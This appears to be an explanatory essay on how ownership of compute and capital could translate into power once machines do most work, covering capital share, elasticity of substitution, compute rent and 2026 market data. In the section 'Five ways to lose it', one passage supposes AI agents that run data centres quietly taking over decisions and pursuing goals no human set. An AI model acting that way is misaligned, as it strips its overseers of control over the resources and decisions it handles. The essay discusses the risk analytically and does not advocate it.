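# Control over compute and capital as a source of power when machine intelligence is abundant

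## What does it mean to control compute and capital?

In an economy where machines can do most of the work that people are now paid to do, controlling compute and capital means deciding what productive machinery does and for whose benefit. Economists approach this control through the division of income between workers and owners, and political theorists through property and the force that backs it. The two approaches meet because most people today, even those who own very little, can bargain by withholding labour that employers need. If machines did the same work for less, that bargaining position would weaken, and both income and influence might depend far more on who holds the machines.

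Much of this concerns an economy that does not yet exist, so a good deal of the argument relies on models. The terms in those models are simple, but several have everyday meanings that can mislead.

### Compute, capital and rent

Compute means the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and the chips and data centres that supply it. Because data centres mix chips of different makes and ages, analysts often state their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that could do the same amount of computing.

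In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after automation, the economist Philip Trammell uses "capital" to mean everything productive besides labour, from a barber's chair and scissors to the equipment in a factory. Compute is therefore one kind of capital, alongside robots, power stations and software. The word also covers the wealth that buys such things, so a share in a chip company counts as capital even if its holder owns no chips.

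The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of capital instead of to workers. In developed countries it has ranged between 20 and 40 per cent, according to Trammell. At 30 per cent, owners receive $30 of every $100 and workers $70, though many people are both.

Full automation assumes that machines can do every task production needs, so a shortage of human labour no longer limits output. No economy meets this condition, which is stronger than "very capable AI". Trammell points out that if a few essential goods still needed people, demand for those workers could soar and labour's share of income might rise. Under full automation, he expects capital's share to rise towards 100 per cent. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reaches the same limit in a formal model, where the distribution of capital alone determines who earns what before tax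 in the long run.

The term "rent" causes the most confusion. In economics it means income above what is needed to keep a resource in use, and it comes from scarcity. Trammell illustrates this with a desert where a few people own all the oases and live well by selling water. If one of them digs a new oasis, that owner gains. But if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by a larger factor than the supply grows, and together they earn less than when they started.

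A data centre can take the place of the oasis in this example. Suppose $3 billion a year covers its electricity, repairs, replacement chips and the return that investors could get elsewhere. If a customer who can find no other free capacity pays $4 billion, the extra $1 billion is rent. Once rivals have built enough data centres, the rent disappears, but customers must still pay the other $3 billion or nobody will keep the data centre running. So owners of abundant compute could still earn an ordinary income, and a very large one in total, without earning any rent.

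*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) derives a version of this for AI. In its model, compute earns lasting rent only while its effective throughput, the work the chips can get through, remains a binding limit on the economy. The paper contains simulations but no empirical data, and according to its disclosure, the proofs still need a final human check. The model shows what to measure, but whether the limit will bind is an empirical question.

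### Owning, directing and switching off

"I control this data centre" could mean that I own it, that I decide what it computes, or that I can physically turn it on and off. People don't usually distinguish these meanings because in ordinary cases the same person has all three kinds of control. The owner of a bicycle, for example, also decides where to ride it and can lock it.

Ownership is the legal claim to an asset and to the income it yields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) describes private property as a system that gives particular people, families or firms the authority to decide how resources are used. In its example, Jennifer owns a steel factory and may close it in her own interest, even if this harms her employees and the town. She has separate rights to use the factory, exclude others from it, license others to use it, and transfer it altogether.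 An owner can hand over some of these rights and keep the rest, so many philosophers call ownership a bundle of rights. The right to exclude is usually considered the most important, but some theorists put more weight on the owner's power to set the agenda for the resource. Jennifer has both, so the disagreement hardly matters in her case, but it matters a great deal for a landlord, whose tenant sets the agenda during the lease.

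That second power is direction, the power to decide what an asset is for, whether or not one owns it. Somebody can gain direction through a lease, a job, a shareholder vote or a password. Direction can also be separate from income. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, a survey of proposals for sharing wealth after full automation, stress that control has more than one dimension. A government might tax automated firms and send every citizen a cheque, or it might give every citizen shares in those firms, with or without votes. In the model of *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the cheque and the share can produce the same distribution of income after tax. Under the cheque, though, ownership stays concentrated, and the owners have a reason to lobby for cheques that grow more slowly than their profits. A citizen who receives cheques can therefore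 depend on a political decision that somebody else would like to reverse, unlike a shareholder with the same income.

Control over compute also includes the ability to shut others out of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that this is possible because chips are physical objects, whereas restricting access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder. Trammell and Ho imagine a more extreme scheme in which each citizen receives some valuable equipment fitted with a device that lets her direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. They acknowledge that this sounds cartoonish and that a bad version would carry immense risks, but they offer it to show what tangible control would look like.

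Their imaginary device lets its holder direct the machine, which most real switches do not. Someone who can only cut the power can veto any use of the machine but cannot choose what it does. That veto may help a lot in a negotiation, but it is not enough to get a disease cured.

### Christiano's definition

These are all powers that people hold. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2014) instead defines control in terms of values. He finds the notions of "who" and "controls" dubious and would like to eliminate them. He suggests thinking of people and organisations as mixtures of values that may conflict, and asking which values control which resources. On his definition, values control resources when "those resources are being applied in the service of those values". He means "values" broadly, including both a utilitarian moral theory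 and one politician's self-interest. He then uses the definition in a simple model of capital accumulation.

Christiano's measure of control does not depend on legal title. Suppose a founder leaves a billion dollars to a foundation for fighting malaria, and after her death the trustees spend most of it on a luxurious headquarters and on conferences in pleasant places. The foundation legally owned the money throughout, but by Christiano's measure the founder's values lost control of most of it to the trustees' taste for comfort. Conversely, if an employee owns nothing but can steer a research budget towards the problem she cares about, her values control that budget.

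Christiano thinks this kind of slippage is normal among humans. Any owner may die, so she needs managers who can act for her, and managers who share her values exactly are hard to find. Each generation uses the same resources for slightly different ends. Even one person's values change unpredictably over a lifetime.

One problem with the definition is that it measures only the outcome. If a government happens to spend its budget exactly as some citizen would have chosen, then by this definition her values control the budget, although nobody consulted her and nobody would have listened. That seems too generous, because the money would not go elsewhere if she changed her mind. Similarly, it would be odd to call an owner powerful, rather than lucky, if her machines serve her today but would carry on in the same way after she ordered them to stop.

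Full control seems to require both meeting Christiano's test, which concerns where the resources go, and direction, which concerns whose decision sends them there. People who set objectives keep full control when the resources serve those objectives and would be redirected if the objectives changed.

### A $10 billion data centre

Ownership, use and control of a single data centre can be split among many parties, as in this hypothetical case. A data centre that cost $10 billion to build belongs to a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud and data-centre companies (defined here as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). The hyperscaler leases it to a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Pension funds hold the developer's shares on behalf of several million savers. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human oversight, run the site day to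 day, scheduling computing jobs, buying electricity and ordering parts. The country where the data centre stands can tax or seize it.

Suppose too that the savers want a secure retirement and want the chips used for medicine, not weapons. Their funds have passed these wishes to the developer's board, which has adopted them. Who controls the data centre?

| Party | What it owns | What it directs | Can it switch the site off? |
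|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | The building and the chips | Little, until the lease ends | Yes, though the lease may forbid it |
| AI developer | Its models, and the right to use the site for a time | Which jobs the chips run | Only its own jobs |
| Pension funds, for the savers | Shares in the developer | The choice of directors, if the shares carry votes | No |
| AI agents | Nothing | Hourly operations | Yes, if they hold the operating passwords |
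| The country | Nothing, unless it seizes the site | Whatever its laws and taxes reach | Yes, by force if need be |

No party in the table has every form of control. The savers, whose objectives the arrangement supposedly serves, are the furthest removed from the machines. They have a claim on funds that own part of a company that rents the data centre.

The last row is also too simple, because more than one country may have a claim. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but 48 per cent by investment value, which the paper uses as a stand-in for computing capacity. The paper calls this an initial estimate, because no operator could be identified for 53 per cent of the projects. Whatever the exact figure, a state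 can assert jurisdiction over its own companies abroad as well as over what happens on its territory. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to answer government requests for data wherever the data is held. If our cloud company is foreign, its home government can therefore assert a claim too. The paper distinguishes such a claim from actual control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

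### Five ways to lose it

When everything works, the chips run medical research, the dividends arrive, and the board would change course if the savers asked. Each of the other parties, and one party outside the building, could end this arrangement in its own way.

Richer owners could outgrow the savers. Suppose the machines at the $10 billion site still follow every instruction the savers give, while a few much wealthier people reinvest nearly all their income and come to own data centres worth $10 trillion. The savers' site is then worth a thousandth as much as those data centres, and their objectives shape less and less of the world. Trammell expects something like this under full automation, with capital concentrating among those who start richest and save most.

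Suppliers could also put pressure on the developer. Suppose its lease with a cloud company comes up for renewal when it has nowhere else to run its models. The cloud company could double the price or demand a say in what the models do, and the developer would have to accept those terms, even though the cloud company never agreed to serve the savers' objectives.

Managers could ignore the savers. The developer's executives might move the chips from medicine to a product that makes them famous, or to a weapons contract, and tell the funds about it late and vaguely. Economists call the party whose objectives count the principal, and the person or program that acts for it the agent. Human managers owe the savers loyalty, but the savers cannot easily see whether they are getting it.

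Machine agents could gain control of compute and capital. The programs that schedule computing jobs might take over more and more decisions until executives approve plans they cannot check, and the programs' goals might differ from anyone's instructions. Christiano hopes it may become possible to design a machine manager that shares its owner's values exactly, but he also sees a risk that influence passes to machines with alien values. This differs from control by executives because the resources could end up serving aims that no human holds, and the threat of losing a salary or going to prison would not deter a machine.

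Finally, the state could overrule them by taxing away the developer's profits or sending soldiers to the gate. When Jennifer's employees occupy her steel factory, she calls the police rather than throwing them out herself. Her decision to close the plant stands because the police enforce it, at public expense. A government can weaken an owner's control without seizing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if public agencies take over enough of the decisions about a building, its "owner" begins to look like a steward of society's choices. Only the state can alter the legal claim itself, which the savers would need in order to resist any of the others.

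## Why would owning resources bring more power when intelligence is cheap?

The savers in that example could lose ground to richer owners even if everyone kept every promise made to them. Christiano's essay gives a simple model of how this could happen, based on the observation that most of next year's resources come from this year's. Whoever controls some of today's resources can use them up, or can invest them and control what they produce. If everybody invested everything, the world would grow richer but each person's share would stay the same, so someone who acquired 1 per cent of the world's resources would still have 1 per cent generations later. But some people would rather spend, so their share falls a little each year, and in the long run the people who keep investing own nearly everything.

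Suppose two families each start with $50 million, and capital earns 5 per cent a year. One family reinvests all its income and the other spends half. After a century the first has about $6.6 billion and the second about $590 million. The second family is far richer than it was, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 per cent to 8 per cent.

Christiano calls this model naive and thinks history refutes it. If it were right, patient investors would have bought most of the world long ago, and we could explain who is rich today by looking at who was rich a thousand years ago, which we can't. He thinks this is because people have always been the most important resource, and no amount of wealth lets its owner control the next generation of them. A duke in 1026 could leave his heir fields, a mill and a castle, but the heir would still need labourers, stewards and soldiers. Many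 of them were not yet born, and the duke could not determine what they would want or how well they would serve. Even slave owners could not control what their slaves' grandchildren would value.

Machines might remove this obstacle. The owner of a machine can also own whatever it makes, including more machines, and Christiano expects engineers to understand the technology they build much better than anybody understands human biology. If cheap machine intelligence pushed wages below subsistence, people's only economic role would be deciding how to use their property, and the naive model would describe the world fairly well. The distribution of influence at that moment might last a very long time. He finds this plausible but "very far from certain".

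The argument holds only if machines obey their owners better than the duke's stewards did and machine labour can replace human labour. Economists have mostly studied the second condition, by looking at how income is divided between capital and workers.

### Hammers and hands

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit unless redistribution or a shock such as a war interrupts it. Trammell and his co-author, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future. In the past, capital needed workers, which kept accumulation from increasing inequality without limit. A carpenter with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and the people who swing them earn more.

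The strength of the correction depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with the other. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, capital and labour are gross substitutes, and extra capital raises the capital share. When it is below 1, they are gross complements, and extra capital lowers the capital share.

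The standard formula for output with a constant elasticity σ is

Y = A [a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and a is the weight on capital. If competition pays every unit of capital and labour what it adds to output, the formula implies that

capital share ÷ labour share = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^ρ

With a weight of 0.35 and today's capital per worker set to 1, the capital share is 35 per cent at any elasticity. If capital per worker then rises a hundredfold while technology stays the same, an elasticity of 0.5 gives ρ = −1 and a right-hand side of 0.54 ÷ 100, so the capital share falls to about 0.5 per cent. An elasticity of 2 gives ρ = ½ and a right-hand side of 0.54 × 10, so the capital share rises to about 84 per cent.

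| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Output | Wages | Total income of owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times as high | 2.3 times as high | Down 98% |
| 1 | 35% | 5 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| 2 | 84% | 17 times | 4.2 times | 42 times |
| Perfect substitutes | 98% | 36 times | Unchanged | 100 times |

The same stock of machines nearly wipes out the owners' income in the first row and multiplies it by 100 in the last. Less intuitively, workers earn more at an elasticity of 2 than at 0.5, although their share of the total is 16 per cent instead of 99.5. A collapse in labour's share therefore doesn't prove that wages have collapsed, and confusing the two is a common mistake in arguments about automation.

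### Complements so far

Piketty put the historical elasticity above 1, but Trammell and Patel side with the more common view that it has been below 1. Their broadest evidence is a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Studies of individual firms and industries have found the same. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, which also supports an elasticity below 1.

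Another argument is based on what inventors choose to work on. Suppose a firm had a hundred workers and a thousand robots, each as good as a worker. Making the robots 1 per cent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 per cent more efficient. But most innovation saves labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. Steady growth suggests the same. If capital could already expand production without more workers, each technical advance should have permanently raised the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly constant pace for centuries.

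Piketty's evidence, on their account, is that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since, and that capital's share of income dipped then instead of rising. They reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years, and that the economist Matthew Rognlie found the opposite pattern after excluding housing and correcting for depreciation and relative prices. Evidence from two countries in one unusual period seems a weak basis for rejecting the rest of the literature.

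However, all 2,419 estimates come from economies in which machines could do only some of the work. Why would the elasticity change when machines can do all of it?

### When the last task goes

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models production as a set of tasks that complement one another, so the slowest ones hold back output. Automating another task raises the capital share, which is the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital. Accumulating more capital lowers it, because the products of automated tasks become so cheap that people spend a smaller part of their income on them. In one example, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Machines eventually do almost everything, yet the capital share levels off at around one third, and workers earn the other two thirds for doing a shrinking set of essential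 tasks.

So nearly complete automation can leave labour's share about where it was in the twentieth century. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model whether humans ever run out of tasks that machines can't do. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task humans can. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them, and assume that machines steadily become able to do more demanding ones. If there is no most difficult task, and enough very difficult ones remain, wages may rise forever. But a human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. If that limits how difficult human work can be, machines reach the limit in finite time and wages collapse.

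The model treats tasks as complements throughout. A house needs both wiring and a roof, and extra roofs can't make up for missing wires. But if a robot can do both jobs, building the house no longer requires a person. The robot can be a perfect substitute for an electrician even though roofing can't substitute for wiring. This is why the historical estimates could all be correct and still stop applying.

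The change can come before machines master the last task. When they take over work faster than capital accumulates, too many people crowd into the tasks that remain, and some end up competing directly with machines. Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

- **Business as usual.** Firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, and wages grow about as they have over the past century.
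- **AGI within 20 years.** Output grows much faster, but wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation.
- **AGI within five years.** The same happens sooner, with growth up to ten times faster than in business as usual.
- **A burst, then a long tail.** Machines take over many tasks quickly, perhaps most office work, but a stubborn remainder is hard to automate. Wages fall, then recover once capital has caught up and labour is scarce again.

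The figures of 20 and five years come from the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023, and the model does not confirm them. The fourth path would be hard to identify from early data because for a while it would look much like the second or third.

### What would a worker earn?

An early growth model by the economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, allows machine workers to do any human job. While computers are expensive, nobody builds such workers, and human wages rise with output per head. Once they are worth building, investors keep adding them until each earns just enough to cover its cost, and a person doing the same job cannot charge more. In his main example, computer prices halve every two years, so wages do too, while economic growth jumps from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year. People who kept a fixed share of the capital would get richer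 at that rate, but people with only their labour might not earn enough to live on.

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, also ties a worker's pay to the machine that could replace her, but arrives at a gentler result. He supposes that a known amount of compute can do any kind of work, and separates work into two sorts. Growth cannot continue without bottleneck work, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure. It can continue without more supplementary work, for which he suggests hospitality, literature and the writing of economics papers. As compute expands, machines take on all the bottlenecks. From then on a worker is worth the compute she saves, and output becomes a simple sum:

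output = A × (compute + the compute needed to replace all workers)

Here A is what one unit of compute produces, and the formula leaves out any supplementary work that stays wholly human.

Suppose a unit of compute produces $10,000 a year and replacing one worker takes ten units. Each worker earns $100,000, because replacing her would tie up ten units that could produce that much elsewhere. If the economy has 100 workers and 1,000 units of compute, the workers together receive $10 million, and so do the owners of compute. If compute grows to 99,000 units, the workers still receive $10 million, while the owners receive $990 million. Wages haven't fallen, but labour's share of income has gone from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Restrepo concludes that this share converges to zero as compute grows.

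He even argues that total wages must be at least as high as before automation began. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they would not accept less outside it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less confident in *Discussion*, a comment on his chapter. Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's workers already live in a partly automated one and could lose from further automation. They note that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

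Hanson and Restrepo disagree mostly because they assume different things are scarce. In Restrepo's economy, doubling compute and labour doubles output, so the value of a unit of compute never falls below A, and neither does the value of the work it replaces. Hanson assumes diminishing returns to all inputs together, as if the economy also needed something fixed, and he lets investors build machines ever more cheaply. Extra machines then drive down the value of all work, whether people or machines do it. Restrepo acknowledges that his no-AI zone fails if production needs another finite resource, since the zone would have to bid for it against the automated economy. Korinek and Suh likewise find that growth eventually stalls and wages collapse when they add fixed factors such as minerals. So a worker's prospects depend a great deal on whether she has to compete with machines for land, energy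 or materials as well as for a job.

### Must returns stay high forever?

The argument so far assumes that capital keeps accumulating, without explaining who would pay for it. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) raises this problem in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. He finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, but disputes that the share will therefore approach 100 per cent. Savers will build another machine only if its return covers depreciation, the value the machine loses each year, plus a reward for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 per cent. If the return falls below that total at some level of capital, accumulation stops there.

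If the elasticity is still 2 and the economy starts with capital worth three years of output, an extra $100 of capital yields about $11.70 a year at first. If $5 of that covers depreciation and savers want $3 for waiting, they keep investing until the growing stock of machines lowers the yield to $8. That happens when capital per worker reaches about 3.7 times its starting level, and the capital share is then 51 per cent. Savers would not fund the hundredfold increase in the table, because at that level $100 of capital would yield only $4.84 a year.

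Albrecht calls this sort of outcome the transition scenario, in which capital's share might settle at 50, 60 or 70 per cent and labour would still matter. He accuses Trammell and Patel of skipping it. He also lists perfect substitution as a separate route to a zero labour share that needs no accumulation, but this concedes too much. In the table's last row, capital and labour are perfect substitutes and wages haven't fallen. Labour's share shrinks only because capital has grown, so his question about who pays for the growth applies there too. It is easier to answer in that case because the yield stays at $11.70 however many machines exist, so an $8 hurdle never deters investment.

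AI might also raise the hurdle. A graphics chip loses value mainly because next year's chip is better, and Albrecht thinks total depreciation of 30 per cent a year is plausible for the most advanced hardware. With another 3 per cent for waiting, each $100 of capital would have to earn $33 a year forever. In the example with an elasticity of 2, technology would have to make the whole economy about eight times as productive before capital could grow without limit, compared with twice as productive under the $8 hurdle.

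Hanson's older model suggests that obsolescence may be a less severe obstacle than Albrecht makes it. Investors in Hanson's model also demand compensation for falling computer prices, and that alone comes to about 35 per cent a year if prices halve every two years. They keep investing because they earn the required percentage on a machine that costs less every year. An old chip loses its resale value but can still compute as much, and the money set aside to replace it buys more computing than before. The model leaves out physical wear, which would slow accumulation. Still, obsolescence partly reflects falling capital prices, which give investors a reason to accumulate more capital.

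Albrecht points out that a shortage of land or energy could also end the process. Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources now account for only about 5 per cent of world income and that this share shows few signs of rising, though they expect it to rise a great deal if solar panels and robot factories eventually cover the planet. Such a shortage would do less for workers' power than it first appears, because workers would gain the income only if their labour were scarce. If sites for power stations became the scarce input, the income would go to whoever owned the sites.

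Albrecht has the stronger case on the narrow question. Labour's share of income would fall to zero only if several conditions held at once and kept holding, and nobody knows whether they will. But an economy in which owners receive 70 per cent of income would already be very different from today's.

### Would people still pay for people?

Some work may stay scarce because customers want a human to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose spectators pay partly to see human struggle, which no amount of compute can supply. They also observe that people spend more on things like healthcare, education and entertainment as they grow richer. If machines made manufactured goods almost free, these could account for much of the remaining spending.

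Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly, is available at any hour and never gets tired. It might be too expensive to run, but he doubts that the patient would insist on a human, or that parents would deny a sick child the best diagnosis because it lacked warmth. In his view, a preference for people only raises the compute needed to replace them. This argument is much less persuasive for sport than for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well.

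Even if machines never replace sprinters, Trammell and Patel's argument holds as long as machine-made alternatives are close enough to stop people from rapidly shifting their spending to the human versions as machine goods become plentiful. Thompson and colleagues, who use the example of athletes, similarly concede that if machines can do enough tasks for output to grow without limit, the economy is fully automated for most purposes, even if some jobs stay human.

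In one version of Hanson's model, customers want certain services only from people, so the parameter that sets labour's share drops from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero. Wages then rise with output again, and the economy doubles every 27 months rather than every 18. Workers could be paid very well even with a small share of such a large economy. Korinek and Suh reach a similar result by supposing that society reserves some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" can keep wages growing after machines can do them.

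Demand for human-made goods could well protect wages, but it protects workers' bargaining power much less. A string quartet that plays for the owner of a thousand data centres may earn more than any quartet does today, but if it goes on strike, the owner only misses a concert, and the data centres keep running.

### What workers can withhold

Some writers on AI think that if machines replaced human workers, losing the leverage that comes from being needed would hurt people more than losing their wages. A government that wants a strong economy has reason to educate its people and keep them reasonably content, and a strike in an essential industry can force concessions. Monthly payments from the state could replace lost wages but would not restore this leverage. The rich depend on workers too, and even a billionaire has trouble turning money into results, because the best scientists are hard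 to identify, may not want the job, and cannot be in two laboratories at once. If a capable AI scientist could be copied onto any number of chips, these difficulties would largely disappear, and money would buy results more directly than it ever has.

The elasticity formula gives a rough estimate of how much output would be lost if every worker walked out. At an elasticity of 0.5, all output would be lost, however many machines there are. At an elasticity of 2, the loss would be 88 per cent with today's capital per worker, and 29 per cent if capital per worker rose a hundredfold. After the same hundredfold rise, the loss would be less than 2 per cent if machines were perfect substitutes for workers. Real strikes are never total, and most workers today have little individual power over an employer, but employers and governments plan knowing that they cannot do without workers as a whole.

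Restrepo likewise writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, while in the economy of his model "we would not be missed". Workers can become dispensable in this way while wages are as high as ever and well before labour's share of income nears zero. It requires only that machines can do all the bottleneck work and that there are enough of them. Albrecht's objection is about the very end of the process, so it weakens the argument about leverage less than the argument about income.

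Not every owner of capital would necessarily gain the leverage that workers lose. A small shareholder who sells their shares in protest is about as easy to replace as a worker in Restrepo's economy. Workers had bargaining power because their labor was scarce, and owners would need either something scarce or enough capital for their decisions to have a noticeable effect.

### The labour share in 2026

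Recent American figures can look like the start of all this. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports official estimates that put labour's share at 63.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2000, 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8 per cent in the second, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The third-quarter figure in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) was 1.6 per cent below its level a year earlier. (That is a percentage change in the share, so it amounts to less than one percentage point.)

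Most of the decline in labour's share came too early for AI to explain it. In S&P Global (2026), that share averages 62.4 per cent in the 1980s, 61.7 per cent in the 1990s and 55.5 per cent since the start of 2020. Haver Analytics, which excludes taxes on production and imports, finds a drop from 69 to 61 per cent between 2000 and 2022. It suggests that earlier waves of software plausibly caused this drop, and concludes from data up to the first quarter of 2026 that a further, AI-driven fall "hasn't happened yet".

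The newest lows in the labour share are not clear evidence that machines are replacing workers either. Gregory Daco, the chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind them largely predate the AI boom. In the second quarter, output grew by 1.7 per cent while hours worked grew by only 0.3 per cent, pay was roughly flat after inflation, and profit margins reached a record. Firms can widen their margins by replacing workers or by raising prices faster than pay. Both lower the labour share, so a fall doesn't show which one happened. The size of the shift also depends on the measure. Trammell and Patel note that the capital share has reached 44 per cent in the American nonfarm business sector, but is lower and has changed less in the economy as a whole.

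A high capital share is weak evidence about how easily capital substitutes for labor. The theory predicts that under full automation, adding capital will stop driving down its return, so testing it requires tracking both the quantity of capital and its return. A more direct sign would be capital that can reproduce itself with less and less human work. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell discusses how to measure this.

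## Will compute stay scarce enough to give its owners power?

Owning most of a resource gives little power if the resource becomes cheap. In the nineteenth century, merchants in New England made fortunes by cutting ice from frozen ponds and shipping it as far as India. Refrigeration ended the trade, and buying every pond in Massachusetts today would give the owner no control over the supply of ice. Chips could become cheap too. Their owners would still earn an ordinary return, but they would have little bargaining power, and the scarcity rent would go to the owners of whatever was still scarce.

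### Two cases of compute rent

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* models where the rent goes in an economy with three goods. Machines make the first, and technology keeps lowering its cost. The supply of the second is fixed, like land in a city center. The third is general resources, which people can consume or turn into the machine-made good. Markets are competitive, so the machine-made good sells at cost unless something limits how much of it firms can make.

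When machine-made goods become cheaper, people may have money left over and use it to bid up the price of land. In the model, total rent on land rises if total spending on machine-made goods falls, and falls if that spending rises. The effect on land therefore depends on how much more people buy as well as on how far the price drops. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on these goods and have less left to bid for land.

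The paper then adds compute in two ways. In the first, the economy has a fixed stock of chips, and firms combine them with other inputs using Cobb-Douglas technology, in which the elasticity of substitution is 1. Chip owners therefore receive a constant share of spending on the machine-made good, set at 35 per cent in the simulation. People want exactly 100 units of the good. As technology improves, those units cost less to make, so spending on them falls towards zero and the owners' rent falls from 64.28 to 0.00000378. The formula implies that productivity rises about fifty-thousandfold as this happens, and that each doubling of productivity cuts the rent by about two-thirds.

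In the second case, the chips put a ceiling on how many units anyone can make, and people want more than that. Better technology lowers the other costs of production but cannot lift output above the ceiling, so customers keep bidding against each other for a limited supply. Whatever firms save on other costs goes to the chip owners, whose rent rises from 445.50 to 606.53. (The numbers are synthetic and have no units, so only their direction matters.)

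Demand matters as much here as the contrast the paper draws between two technologies. If people in the first case kept spending the same amount of money as prices fell, the chip owners would lose nothing. Their rent vanishes because people in the model want only a limited amount. So a forecast that compute rent will disappear rests on the assumptions that better technology can keep getting more out of the existing chips and that people will eventually have enough of what the chips produce.

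In the model, each person's share of the land is a weighted average of the share she already owns and her share of the money people have left after buying machine-made goods. With the equal weights used in the simulation, an extra 10 per cent of the chips gives their owner about 3 per cent more of the land if the ceiling binds. If it does not bind, someone who owned every chip would get practically no extra land.

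Sharing out one scarce asset can therefore increase inequality if somebody else owns the other one. Suppose Ana has 80 per cent of the spare money, thanks to her chips, and 20 per cent of the land, while Ben has the reverse. Each ends up using half the land. If a reformer then divides ownership of the land equally, Ana's use rises to 65 per cent and Ben's falls to 35 per cent, because his larger share of the land had offset her larger share of the money.

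All this concerns income, but the paper acknowledges that ownership may give owners the power to exclude people or set agendas even when rent is zero. Low rents weaken an owner only if customers can go elsewhere. A company that owned all the world's chips and rented them out at cost could still refuse to serve a newspaper it disliked.

### Who earns the margin in 2026?

Profit margins show only roughly who collects the rent today, because they also have to repay years of research and construction. But when a company's margin jumps within a year and its products have changed little, most of the jump is probably rent.

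Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, reported operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, a margin of 67 per cent. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts Nvidia's market share above 80 per cent and argues that the company's decisions largely determine prices.

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures these chips for Nvidia. Its gross margin reached 66.4 per cent in the third quarter, up from 59.5 per cent a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. Its operating margin was 58.7 per cent, according to Zheng (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. TSMC's chairman said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow.

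The biggest change has been in memory. AI processors need a lot of it, particularly high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast type that sits beside the processor. The Korean manufacturer SK hynix had an operating margin of 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (The Korea Times, 2025). A year later, SK hynix (2026) reported a margin of 80 per cent. Its revenue had more than quadrupled, while its operating costs had risen by only about 63 per cent.

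A standard 16-gigabit memory chip cost between $4 and $6 for two and a half years, until the summer of 2025, according to Hardwareluxx's *TeamGroup-CEO zur Speicherkrise* (2026). By September 2026 the price was $48, according to Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point* (2026). Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) reports that three companies make about 90 per cent of the world's DRAM, the main kind of working memory, and that AI data centres will take roughly 70 per cent of this year's supply.

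It is less clear how much rent the data centres keep. Ko, in *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*, reports that an executive at Nebius, which rents out Nvidia chips, says prices per megawatt are rising faster than expected and the company will sell all its 2027 capacity. But companies like Nebius buy scarce chips with borrowed money, and borrowing costs at its rival CoreWeave have jumped, so they may pass most of the rent on to Nvidia and their lenders. The largest cloud companies have more room to profit because they charge higher prices. In September 2026, *AquiLLM* (2026) found specialist firms renting out an H100 for about $2 to $3.50 an hour, while Amazon and Microsoft charged about $7 for the same chip. Some of that gap presumably pays for reliability and other services, and some may exist because customers would find it troublesome to leave.

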